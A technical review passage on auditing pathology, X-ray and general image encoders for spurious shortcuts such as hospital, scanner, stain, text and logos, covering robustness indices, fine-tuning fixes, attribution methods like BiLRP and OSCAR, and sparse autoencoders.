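Encoders trained on more data tend to be more robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and the index. BIFOLD adds that the diversity of the data helps, and that models trained on images paired with text reports do well. But the trend has big exceptions. In Grisi and colleagues' tests on Camelyon, Hibou-L, trained on more than a million slides, scored 0.013, while CONCH, an image-and-text model whose training used about 21,000 slides, scored 0.66. Suppliers vary the training method, model size and data all at once, so this comparison can't show which of them is responsible.

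Hibou-L and CONCH both recognised tumour patches on Camelyon with 97% accuracy, so that test doesn't reveal the difference between them. A nearest-neighbour probe's accuracy at identifying the hospital predicted the encoders' order on the index almost perfectly (a rank correlation of −0.95). The probe was over 90% accurate for every encoder, so the ranking depended on small differences, such as that between 95% and 99.9%. An auditor who only wants to rank encoders on Camelyon would learn about as much from this probe as from the index.

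### Tying the diagnosis to the hospital

A low index suggests that a head could learn the hospital shortcut. To see whether it does, Kömen and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen embeddings while varying how strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis. They measured the strength of this link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other.

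In a sweep with two hospitals and two diagnoses, half of each hospital's training patches show a tumour at V = 0. At V = 0.5, tumours make up 75% of the patches from one hospital and 25% from the other. At V = 1, all the tumours come from one hospital and all the healthy tissue from the other. The total number of patches, the overall share of tumours and the share of patches from each hospital stay the same throughout, so a fall in accuracy can't come from having fewer examples. The test patches are balanced, so at V = 1 half of them are in the conflict group, and a head that relied entirely on the hospital would be right 50% of the time.

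The average performance drop is the mean, over all the settings of V above 0, of

(accuracy at V / accuracy at V = 0) − 1

BIFOLD describes an example from the study in which a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence. The patch came from a hospital that the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue. This is the most dangerous kind of case in the conflict group, because the shortcut makes the model miss a visible cancer.

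Grisi and colleagues repeated the sweep and found that the metric, average performance drop, can be the same for a head that has lost everything it had learned and one that is still useful. On a two-way task, the drop is about 17% both when accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, which is chance, and when it falls from 95% to 79%. They therefore measured the share of above-chance accuracy that a head loses, averaged over the sweep.

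The test covered four whole-slide encoders and used 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals. On new combinations from the same two hospitals, heads on MOOZY and PRISM lost 6.5% and 7.8% of their above-chance accuracy, while heads on TITAN and Prov-GigaPath lost 18.9% and 24.5%. On biopsies from a third source, heads on PRISM lost 8.3%, TITAN 12.6% and Prov-GigaPath 10.7%, while those on MOOZY gained 4.8%. These figures are averages over the whole sweep, including settings where hospital and diagnosis were weakly linked, so they understate the loss when the two coincide completely.

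The robustness index predicts this damage quite well. Across 20 patch encoders, the rank correlation between the index and the loss was between 0.86 and 0.92 on hospitals in the heads' training data. On new hospitals, which matter most to a buyer, it was 0.84 for two datasets and 0.65 for Camelyon. The weaker result is unsurprising because a head can fail at a new hospital for reasons other than the shortcut the researchers planted.

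### Repair without retraining

Kömen and colleagues also tested whether developers could reduce the problem without changing the encoder. One approach, stain normalisation, recolours every image to match a reference before the encoder processes it. Another, batch correction, adjusts the embeddings afterwards. In its simplest form, it subtracts each hospital's average embedding from all of that hospital's embeddings, so that every hospital's embeddings are centred on the same point.

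Both approaches reduced the risk of errors considerably, but combining them did not eliminate the drop in accuracy across hospitals. Recolouring leaves a scanner's sharpness and compression unchanged, and it can remove colour differences that matter for the diagnosis. Batch correction needs enough slides from each hospital to estimate an average, and a developer will not have these for a new customer. It also works poorly when hospital and diagnosis are strongly correlated. If one hospital supplied all the tumours and another all the healthy tissue, subtracting each hospital's average would also remove much of the difference between tumour and healthy tissue.

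In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) offer a further explanation. They infer that corrections to the final embedding come too late to remove the whole scanner effect. In a plot of the final embeddings from the encoder H-Optimus-0, changing the scanner seemed to shift all the patches in roughly the same direction, which subtraction should fix. But a layer-by-layer test showed that the network's ability to match the same tissue across scanners developed only in the last few layers. After fine-tuning, this ability appeared about eight layers earlier and ended up stronger. The inference is plausible, but the test did not include a corrected embedding for comparison, so the PathoROB results are more direct evidence.

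### Fine-tuning ten encoders

Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten encoders to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. They scored each encoder before and after fine-tuning on PathoROB and on three collections of ordinary pathology tasks. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, with gains for every encoder.

| Encoder | Index, average of three datasets | Index on Camelyon | Linear-head score on patch tasks |
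|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 0.478 → 0.907 | 84.4 → 84.6 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 → 0.918 | 0.862 → 0.926 | 85.1 → 85.3 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 0.799 → 0.935 | 84.8 → 85.1 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 → 0.917 | 0.703 → 0.933 | 83.7 → 84.0 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 0.544 → 0.901 | 86.3 → 85.5 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 → 0.885 | 0.382 → 0.872 | 82.4 → 83.0 |
| AquaViT | 0.793 → 0.875 | 0.673 → 0.865 | 82.7 → 82.4 |
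| H0-mini | 0.814 → 0.868 | 0.717 → 0.842 | 83.5 → 82.4 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 0.019 → 0.702 | 79.3 → 80.7 |
| Phikon | 0.476 → 0.630 | 0.011 → 0.244 | 80.2 → 79.8 |

Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned without data from any of the Camelyon hospitals, which makes those gains more convincing. Phikon is still a poor choice, because its score of 0.244 means that about three quarters of its informative neighbours on Camelyon share the hospital but not the diagnosis.

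The reported finding of "no observed trade-off" between robustness and performance is roughly right for the totals. The average score on whole-slide tasks rose for all ten encoders, from 54.9 to 56.6, and predictions of gene activity improved for nine. But linear heads did slightly worse on patch tasks with four of the ten encoders, by at most 1.1 points, and calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, got worse for five. Some of this is hard to see in the overall ranking on patch tasks because the ranking also counts resistance to deliberately manipulated images, which improved for every encoder. UNI2-h moved up in that ranking even though its scores for linear heads, learning from few examples and outlining tissue all fell.

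Waiv released two of the ten encoders, but outsiders can't yet check how the fine-tuning works because, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out, the preprint does not describe the training data or the objective. The later study offers an open alternative, SPECTRA, which uses the PLISM slides. During training, the encoder gets a patch from one combination of scanner and stain and has to find the same spot among 900 patches from another. All 900 share the same scanner and stain, so only the tissue can identify the match. SPECTRA raised the average index for all seven encoders in the study, by 0.05 to 0.37.

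SPECTRA's results also show a possible drawback. On one cancer classification task built from TCGA, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. The earlier scores may have been too high because the original encoders let the classifier rely on hospital signatures, in which case the drop is desirable. Or the fine-tuning may have erased some useful biology. The researchers say their experiments can't distinguish these explanations. On PathoROB's TCGA patches, where the hospital doesn't predict the class, accuracy rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. This fits the first explanation slightly better, although the tasks differ.

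### What the index misses

Some patches don't affect the score. In the imaginary audit above, the third patch had ten neighbours that shared both its class and its hospital, so it contributed nothing. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10–46% of Camelyon patches contribute to the score, depending on the encoder. The first informative neighbour was typically about the 149th nearest, but the index examines only 11. Two encoders can therefore be scored on largely different patches.

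Their alternative looks outward from every patch until it finds the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind. It then compares the average distances:

margin = (distance to OS − distance to SO) / (distance to OS + distance to SO)

A negative margin means that a patch is closer to the wrong class from its own hospital than to the right class from other hospitals. The median margin ranks the encoders much as the index does, but the full set of margins shows how many patches are at risk. The margin was zero or below for 13% of patches with Virchow2, one of the best encoders on Camelyon, and for 99% with Hibou-L.

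Both measures need a label for the spurious feature. With only the hospital's name, an auditor cannot tell whether the encoder responds to the stain, the scanner or the mix of patients. Filiot and colleagues examined Phikon-v2's embeddings of slides from five Dutch hospitals. Patches from the three hospitals with the same scanner model formed a single cluster, while the other two hospitals, which used different scanners, each formed their own. Much of the hospital signature in this encoder may therefore come from the scanner. If so, replacing a hospital's scanner could disrupt a product even though the hospital label stays the same. An index based on hospital names would also not detect a feature that varies within each hospital, such as a change of dye supplier halfway through the archive.

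A score also depends on which hospitals are in the benchmark. PathoROB's index for Camelyon compares two hospitals with different scanners. Phikon-v2 would presumably have scored much better if the index had compared two of the three hospitals that share a scanner. Overlap with the training data can also raise an encoder's score. Midnight-12k was trained only on TCGA slides, and its margins improved far more than any other encoder's when Grisi and colleagues switched from other slides to TCGA slides. It still came first without the TCGA slides, so the overlap explains only part of its lead. For a hospital outside the benchmark, the index gives a buyer reason to expect better or worse behaviour, but the buyer still has to test the product on local slides.

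The index may also become less informative as suppliers start to aim for it. BIFOLD says that new encoders now report PathoROB scores alongside accuracy, and that Waiv's public comparison site includes the benchmark. Even without training on the benchmark, a supplier can raise its score by using it to choose among models. The SPECTRA researchers used PathoROB scores to decide when to stop training each encoder, and acknowledge that this makes their reported gains "optimistically biased". Other tests suggest that their improvement is real, since average scores on 38 slide-level tasks that played no part in the choice rose for all seven encoders. But if a supplier tries hundreds of training recipes and releases the one with the best index, its score will partly reflect luck with the benchmark's particular hospitals.

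Several of the people who measure robustness also have a commercial interest in the results. PathoROB is a joint project of BIFOLD and Aignostics, a Berlin company that develops pathology models. *Atlas 2* (2026) presents Aignostics' own encoder as a leader in both performance and robustness, and uses PathoROB to support the robustness claim. De Jong did the 2025 study independently, after leaving Kaiko, another company in the field, and before joining Aignostics. The ten encoders in Waiv's study include one of the company's own and both Phikon encoders, whose development Filiot led. Sophont developed SPECTRA and also built one of the seven encoders that SPECTRA improved.

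These ties have not obviously distorted the scores. Phikon and Phikon-v2 had the lowest starting scores in Waiv's own table. Grisi and colleagues, who work at a university hospital, got similar results when they ran the index themselves, and an encoder Grisi had helped build scored near the bottom. The choice of hospitals and metrics is harder to check by rerunning the benchmark, because every rerun uses the same ones. An independent auditor could avoid this problem and the tuning problem by collecting slides from other hospitals, keeping them private and computing the index on them.

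## Explaining why the model treats two inputs as alike

Probes and the robustness index both need a label for the suspected feature, so they can find only features that someone thought to record. Attribution methods show which parts of an image a model responds to, and a person judges whether those parts ought to matter. Auditors usually apply these methods to finished classifiers. An encoder needs an extra step because it makes no prediction to explain.

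### Dividing an output among the parts of an image

Attribution divides a model's output among the parts of the input that contributed to it. A linear head's score is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, so the first number in the embedding contributes w₁h₁. Attributing the score to pixels is harder because the encoder has many layers.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output at the last layer and splits it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each one contributed. It then splits each share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The result is a heatmap whose values should add up to roughly the output it explains.

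An auditor could make one heatmap for each number in an embedding, but there may be a thousand of them, and none has a name or a right answer. Two embeddings together are easier to interpret. If an encoder places two X-rays close together, the auditor can ask what they have in common. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, answers this by explaining the similarity of the two embeddings, which it measures with the dot product:

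similarity = h₁h′₁ + h₂h′₂ + … + h_d h′_d

where the h's are the first image's embedding and the h′'s are the second's. BiLRP makes an LRP heatmap for every number in both embeddings, then combines them:

BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(hₖ) ⊗ LRP(h′ₖ)

The symbol ⊗ means that we multiply every value in the first heatmap by every value in the second. This gives a score for each pair of regions, one from each image, and the scores add up to the similarity.

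Suppose the embedding has two numbers and each X-ray has two regions, the lungs and some printed text. LRP divides the numbers like this:

| | Image A: lungs | Image A: text | Image A: total | Image B: lungs | Image B: text | Image B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second number | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The similarity is 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14. BiLRP divides it among four pairs of regions:

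| Region in A | Region in B | From the first number | From the second number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Lungs | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 |
| Lungs | Text | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 3 |
| Text | Lungs | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 2 |
| Text | Text | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 6 |

The lungs alone account for only 3 of the 14 points, and text is involved in the other 11. If both patients have pneumonia, the encoder correctly treats their X-rays as similar, but mostly because of text, which isn't evidence of pneumonia.

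A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so two such images have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs. Users of BiLRP therefore add up the scores within patches and draw lines between the patches that contribute most.

### Text on COVID-19 X-rays

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used BiLRP to look for shortcuts in encoders. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

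The medical example imitates the early months of the pandemic, when researchers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients and combined them with older archives. All 342 positive images came from a public collection on GitHub, which also supplied 193 negative ones. The other 2,597 negatives came from a pre-pandemic archive from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The encoder was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions.

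Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to show that text-like annotations accounted for much of the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 X-rays. They then trained a linear head on the frozen embeddings. Its class-balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative images, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH test image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images from GitHub as COVID-19.

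That 40% is 10 of 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Even 20% would be a serious problem in a clinic. An ordinary test would have missed the problem. About 94% of the training negatives came from the NIH, and if the test negatives had come from the two sources in the same proportions, the overall false-positive rate would have been about 2.5%.

The similarities that BiLRP explains bear directly on the head's errors. The head was a support vector machine, whose score for a new image x has the form

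f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + θ

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the training images, k is the similarity, θ is a constant and the α's are weights set in training. If a new X-ray resembles the positive training images because of its text, the text raises its COVID-19 score. Kauffmann and colleagues explain the false positives in this way. Annotations on the NIH images tend to be in the upper right corner. The GitHub negatives have different annotations, so they don't look much like the NIH negatives that the head learned from.

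However, the formula also shows why a feature can dominate the similarities even if the head doesn't use it. If every X-ray had the same text, the text would add the same amount to every similarity and could not help the head separate the classes. BiLRP therefore shows how prominently a feature is encoded, but whether a head uses the feature also depends on the head's training data.

An LRP heatmap of the head's own predictions highlights the annotations, which supports the explanation. But Kauffmann and colleagues did not test it by removing the annotations to see whether the false positives disappeared. The two collections probably differ in other ways too, such as image processing, and the head could have used any of these differences to tell them apart.

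BiLRP needs neither task labels nor a record of each image's source, which Kauffmann and colleagues present as an advantage over comparing accuracy by source. But the auditor still has to choose which pairs to examine. The 2,992 training images form about 4.5 million pairs, and the preprint shows a handful. In its supplement, both X-rays in each pair share a class and a source, so the demonstration used labels even though the method doesn't require them. An auditor without labels could start with the most similar pairs or with a random sample.

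### Trucks with logos and fish with people

Kauffmann and colleagues also examined three general image encoders. CLIP learns from captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins are self-supervised and learn by matching altered copies of the same photograph. They compared these encoders with a supervised network trained on labelled images.

One task was to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Many of the garbage-truck photographs have a logo in the lower left corner, and BiLRP showed that CLIP matched these photographs by the logo, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the trucks. The other task was to distinguish 16 kinds of fish, some of which often appear in the hands of the person who caught them. Here all three encoders responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish, and CLIP concentrated on faces.

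To see whether this mattered, the researchers changed the test images so that the logo or the person no longer indicated the class. They added the logo to every truck photograph. For the fish, they kept only photographs with people and reweighted the classes to remove the association. The table shows the accuracy of linear heads in percent.

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
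|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result matches the BiLRP finding. CLIP lost 4.5 points of accuracy, or 18 of the 400 test photographs, while none of the other networks lost as much as one point. Of CLIP's errors, 55% were other trucks that it now called garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other networks. CLIP was still more accurate than SimCLR on the photographs with logos, so an auditor who chose an encoder only because it lacked the shortcut could end up with a less accurate classifier.

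The fish result is less clear because the supervised network, which responded mainly to the fish, also lost 2.0 points on the photographs with people and 4.3 on those without. Some of each model's loss may therefore come from the choice of photographs rather than a shortcut. On the photographs with people, Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, far more than the supervised network, but SimCLR (3.6) and CLIP (2.7) did not lose much more than it did. The kinds of error are stronger evidence that SimCLR uses a shortcut. For both SimCLR and Barlow Twins, more than 70% of errors put a fish into one of the six classes that most often include people, compared with 55% for the supervised network.

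### Is the training method to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these shortcuts come more from how the encoders learn than from their data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins crop each photograph at random and learn to match the crops. A person in the middle of the picture appears in most crops and is enough to match them, so the training amplifies features of people and can suppress those of the fish. A logo in the corner is often cropped out, which may be why these encoders ignore it. CLIP learns to match each image to its caption, and text and faces in the image often help.

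The main evidence for the argument is that different encoders had different shortcuts. But CLIP also learned from different images than the others, so differences between its shortcuts and theirs could come from the method or the data. Comparing SimCLR and Barlow Twins with the supervised network gives better evidence, because their standard versions learn from the same photographs as that network. Ramos and colleagues' experiment with image processing also supports the argument, since the traces became harder to read when they retrained a vision-language encoder with heavier image alterations.

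The data still matters when the head is trained. CLIP's sensitivity to logos did harm only because logos were correlated with garbage trucks in the photographs used for that training. But if the training method is the main cause of the sensitivity, a supplier can't expect to fix it just by collecting more images and training in the same way. An auditor could also use the training method to decide what to look for, such as sensitivity to text in an encoder trained on captions.

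### Removing the text detectors

Kauffmann and colleagues tried to repair CLIP itself so that every product built on it would benefit. In an early layer of the network, they removed the feature maps (grids that record where a visual pattern occurs) that responded most strongly to text. Removing five maps raised accuracy on the trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original photographs stayed about the same, at 85.2%.

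Removing 10 maps worked equally well, so the result doesn't depend on finding exactly the right number. Removing 20 reduced accuracy to 81.2% on both sets, presumably because some of those maps also detected useful patterns.

The preprint reports no such repair for PubMedCLIP, so it doesn't show that removing text detectors would reduce the false positives on X-rays, where the two sources may also differ in ways unrelated to text. It reports no repair for the fish either. Pruning seems less suited to that problem, because removing a feature that an encoder overemphasises can't add details of the fish that it never learned to represent.

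Removing a feature from a shared model can also harm products that need it. Text on an X-ray is spurious for diagnosing COVID-19, but a product that checks whether a technician has marked the left side correctly has to read it. A supplier who prunes the encoder removes the feature for every customer, unless the supplier also offers the unpruned version. Repairing each product separately avoids this but repeats the work for every task, which Kauffmann and colleagues doubt is sustainable.

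### When the auditor does not know what to look for

In both main examples, the researchers had a good idea of what they might find, because earlier work on supervised models had reported the garbage-truck logo and the use of text markers in COVID-19 X-rays. This makes it hard to judge how well BiLRP would do in an audit where nobody knows the shortcut in advance.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training images to obtain models that verifiably relied on them, then tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to a user who did not know about the artefacts. They tested attribution methods, methods that measure a model's sensitivity to a concept such as stripes, and methods that rank training examples by their influence on a prediction.

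None of the explanation methods was effective when the artefact was unknown, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution also gave false alarms, suggesting that models relied on a spurious signal when they did not. An auditor could therefore miss a real shortcut and report one that doesn't exist.

This was not a test of BiLRP, but BiLRP multiplies LRP heatmaps together, so errors in the heatmaps will carry over to its results. Text is also an easy case because anyone can see that it isn't part of the patient. If the lines between two X-rays ended in a slightly blurred area beside the lungs, an auditor might not think anything was wrong.

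*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more positive view, stating in its title that some explanations "may be effective" at detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to compare types of explainer on this task. Like the work of Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of models with and without the spurious signal. That works in research, but an auditor with a single encoder from a supplier has no version without the signal to compare it with.

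### The right place but the wrong property

A heatmap can also mislead when it highlights the right region, because it shows where the relevant information is but not which property of that region the model uses. On a pathology slide, for instance, the tumour cells carry the hospital's stain as well as the signs of cancer. A heatmap that highlights the tumour would look reassuring whether the model relied on the shape of the cells or the shade of the stain.

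The best evidence for this problem is indirect. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) used attribution to locate shortcut regions in several kinds of image, then weakened the model's internal features there. On lymph-node slides and skin photographs, where the shortcut was the medical centre or the source of the image, this barely changed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. The average effect ranged from widening the gap by 1.2 points to narrowing it by 1.7. The researchers suggest that staining, colour calibration and texture are hard to isolate by location because they are spread across the image.

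Other explanations are possible, because suppression can fail even when stain is not involved. On chest X-rays, the same method narrowed the gap by about 13 points for one network design and not at all for another.

One remedy is to attribute the model's output to properties of the input as well as to locations in it. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with a detector of manufacturing defects. Its heatmaps fell mostly on real defects, but its score also depended on fine-grained noise in the background. When a smoother method of resizing images removed this noise, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Adding a blur before training largely fixed the problem.

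### Comparing heatmaps across a whole dataset

Two newer methods from a group at King's College London are meant to make attribution depend less on a person looking at individual images. Both compare the model under audit with other models.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called OSCAR. Suppose an auditor suspects that a detector of pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, relies on the patient's sex. The auditor trains a reference model, which also detects effusion but learns from data in which effusion is equally common in men and women, and another model that predicts sex. The auditor then makes heatmaps for all three models, divides each image into a grid and ranks the squares by importance. Each model's profile consists of the median rank of each square across the test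 images.

If the detector relies on sex, its profile should resemble the sex model's. Some resemblance is to be expected anyway, because all three models look at chests. OSCAR therefore uses linear regression to remove whatever the reference model's profile explains, and correlates what is left:

ρ = corr(e_detector, e_sex)

where each e is the part of a model's profile that the reference profile can't predict. A high ρ means that the detector departs from the reference model in the same places as the sex model does.

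Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. When they trained detectors on data with very few conflict cases, the correlation ρ was between 0.76 and 0.97. They then raised the share of conflict cases in the face and X-ray data to 40%, which should weaken the shortcut. The correlation fell towards zero on the X-rays and became negative on the faces.

A probe was much less informative. For one network on the X-rays, it predicted sex from the detector's internal features with an AUC of 0.924 when the training data was heavily biased and 0.909 when it was balanced. Sex was encoded almost equally in both detectors, although the biased one did much worse on its worst-served group. With a second network, the AUC fell further, from 0.877 with biased data to 0.758 with balanced data, so a probe is not always this insensitive.

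OSCAR also reports p-values, which it calculates by shuffling the grid squares. These p-values are probably too small, because shuffling treats the squares as independent. The main heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's last layers and enlarges it to fit the image, so neighbouring squares have similar values.

Knowing where the shortcut was helped much more on faces than on X-rays. When the researchers reduced the weight of the shortcut regions, one network's accuracy on the worst-served group of faces rose from 21% to 75%. On X-rays, the same network improved only from 26% to 30%, and another network's accuracy fell slightly. The researchers suggest that sex-related cues in X-rays, such as the shadow of breast tissue, are more spread out, and say that the right regions are harder to emphasise because effusion has no fixed location.

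### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A single profile for a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. The 2026 study therefore keeps a separate map for each image and sorts the maps into recurring patterns called shortcut groups. Most experiments had eight groups per dataset. On chest X-rays, the regions linked to sex were mostly around the breast shadow or below the lungs, and some groups consisted almost entirely of images from one sex.

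Achara and colleagues propose using the groups to decide which images a person should check. They calculated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. Across five datasets and two network designs, the riskiest 20% of images contained between 32% and 74% of the errors, whereas a random 20% would contain about 20%.

The shortcut maps don't seem to be the main reason for this success. A simpler score, which measures how little the audited model's heatmap agrees with the reference model's, found more errors in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and network. The score for agreement with the attribute model, which measures signs of the shortcut, did much worse and was no better than chance on the lymph-node slides. An auditor who has trained a reference model could also list the images on which it and the audited model give different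 answers, but the comparison does not include this method.

The selection also changes when the developer retrains the models. On average, two training runs shared only 26% to 53% of their selected images, so an auditor should treat the list as a starting point rather than a stable description of the model.

OSCAR and the shortcut groups both examine a model that already has a task, so neither can replace BiLRP for an encoder that has no task head. An auditor could apply them to trial heads, which should take less training than in these studies because the encoder can stay frozen. Like probes, both methods require the auditor to name the suspected attribute and have labels for it. The 2026 study suggests first using methods that search for groups of images with unusually high error rates, then testing, one at a time, the attributes those images share.

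## Finding spurious features nobody has named

An auditor who has no list of suspected features needs a method that proposes candidates. Researchers have tried grouping similar cases, splitting embeddings into components, inspecting the weights of a trained head and prompting a language model for suggestions. These methods search a whole dataset, whereas BiLRP, which also needs no list, explains one pair of images at a time. A person or a second model still has to decide which candidates are spurious, because nothing in the data marks a pattern as irrelevant to the disease.

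### Grouping heatmaps and errors

Suppose an auditor trains a trial head and makes a heatmap for each of the 2,000 X-rays it calls positive. That is too many to compare by eye, but a clustering algorithm can sort them into groups, and a person can look at a few from each. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) as a method that clusters heatmaps to find the strategies a classifier uses repeatedly for a class. With Kauffmann and colleagues' garbage trucks, SpRAy would ideally separate the heatmaps that highlight the corner logo from those that highlight the truck.

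SpRAy works best when the shortcut occupies its own region of the image, unlike a hospital's stain, which also covers the tumour. Like BiLRP, it is affected by any errors in the heatmaps and relies on a person to recognise what is wrong.

Slice discovery groups a classifier's errors by the similarity of their embeddings, then looks for what each group has in common. The Domino method uses embeddings that images share with text, so it can attach a description to each group. The radiologist in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study did something similar by hand and noticed that many of the X-rays with missed pneumothoraces showed no chest drain. An algorithm might find this group too, but it could have trouble describing it because these X-rays share the absence of an object.

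Slice discovery also depends on the model making errors on the held-out data. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, point out that error-based methods only work if that data contains counterexamples to the shortcut. If every pneumothorax in the test set had a drain, a detector that relied on drains would miss none of them, and there would be no missed cases to group. Even when there are errors, a group of them may just be hard cases, such as very small pneumothoraces.

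### The bird feeder and the hummingbird

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for shortcuts in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, without relying on errors. For each image, they listed the contributions to a linear head's score for its class (w₁h₁, w₂h₂ and so on). For each class, they applied principal component analysis to these lists, which finds the directions in which the images of that class differ most. They could then rewrite the score as

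score = α₁ + α₂ + … + constant

where each α is the contribution of one component. If some of the hummingbird photographs show a bird feeder and others do not, one component may end up measuring the feeder.

To see what a component measures, the researchers changed a plain grey image to make that component's α as large as possible. This tends to produce meaningless noise with an ordinary network, so they used one trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. For each class, they kept the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to that class. A person then looked at each component's generated image and the five training photographs with the highest α, along with heatmaps for all six. The generated image for one hummingbird component showed a bird feeder with no bird. About 15% of the hummingbird training photographs show a feeder, and another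 15% show part of one.

Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. The researchers then collected real photographs that show a spurious feature without the object it is associated with. Several networks labelled empty bird feeders as hummingbirds and graffiti as freight cars. Some photographs of bees on a feeder were also labelled as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for bees.

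The Spurious ImageNet test set contains 75 such photographs for each of 100 of the features. A network's score is the AUC for telling real members of a class from photographs that show only the spurious feature, using the network's predicted probability for the class. A network that doesn't rely on the feature should score close to 1. The table compares networks trained only on ImageNet with networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

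| Network | Trained on ImageNet only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Pretrained, then fine-tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.943 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.917 |

Pretraining helped, probably in part because the larger collection has separate classes for bird feeders, eucalyptus and other objects that networks use as cues, as they do with eucalyptus for koalas. ConvNeXt-L lost about a quarter of this advantage during fine-tuning, and ViT-B lost about a sixth. A supplier's good score therefore mostly carried over to the fine-tuned network. Some classes, such as flagpole and bookshop, remained strongly affected even though the average improved.

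The scores are better for comparing networks than for estimating how often a bird feeder would cause a misclassification. Neuhaus and colleagues included only photographs that at least two of four chosen networks had misclassified, so the test set is harder than a random sample of bird feeder photographs.

The method needs a trained head and labelled classes, so an auditor can't run it on an encoder alone. It also favours features that a person can recognise as objects that don't belong to the class, such as a bird feeder. A difference in scanner sharpness could change the score just as much, but someone who spends 45 seconds on a class would be unlikely to notice it.

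### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder splits embeddings into components without using classes or a head. It is a small network that rewrites each embedding as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The hope is that each number in the new list, called a feature, will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a rib or a chest drain. In a common form, it turns the embedding h into features f and then uses these to reconstruct the embedding:

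f = max(0, Ah + a)

ĥ = Bf + b

Training chooses A, a, B and b to minimise, on average over many embeddings,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Training also fixes the length of each column of B, because otherwise it could reduce the second penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging B. *PSF-Med* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the medical vision-language model MedGemma, and about 77 of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features are active for each token (a small piece of the model's input).

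*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) applies the method to medical imaging encoders and reports that ten features recover 87.8% of downstream performance. A separate language model judged that features correspond to single concepts. This makes inspection much more practical, because a person can look at the X-rays that activate a feature most strongly. But the ten most useful features for a task may include a shortcut, and a weaker one may be among the thousands of features that nobody inspects.

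*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a way to automate the inspection for pneumothorax. A model receives a row of chest X-rays with an overlay on the patches where one feature is most active. It rates the feature from 0, for evidence of pneumothorax itself, to 10, for clearly spurious. Its instructions let it flag anything outside the pneumothorax but also list examples, including chest drains, electrodes, image borders and printed text. The autoencoder can find features that nobody has named, but the rating still relies partly on a list of known spurious features.

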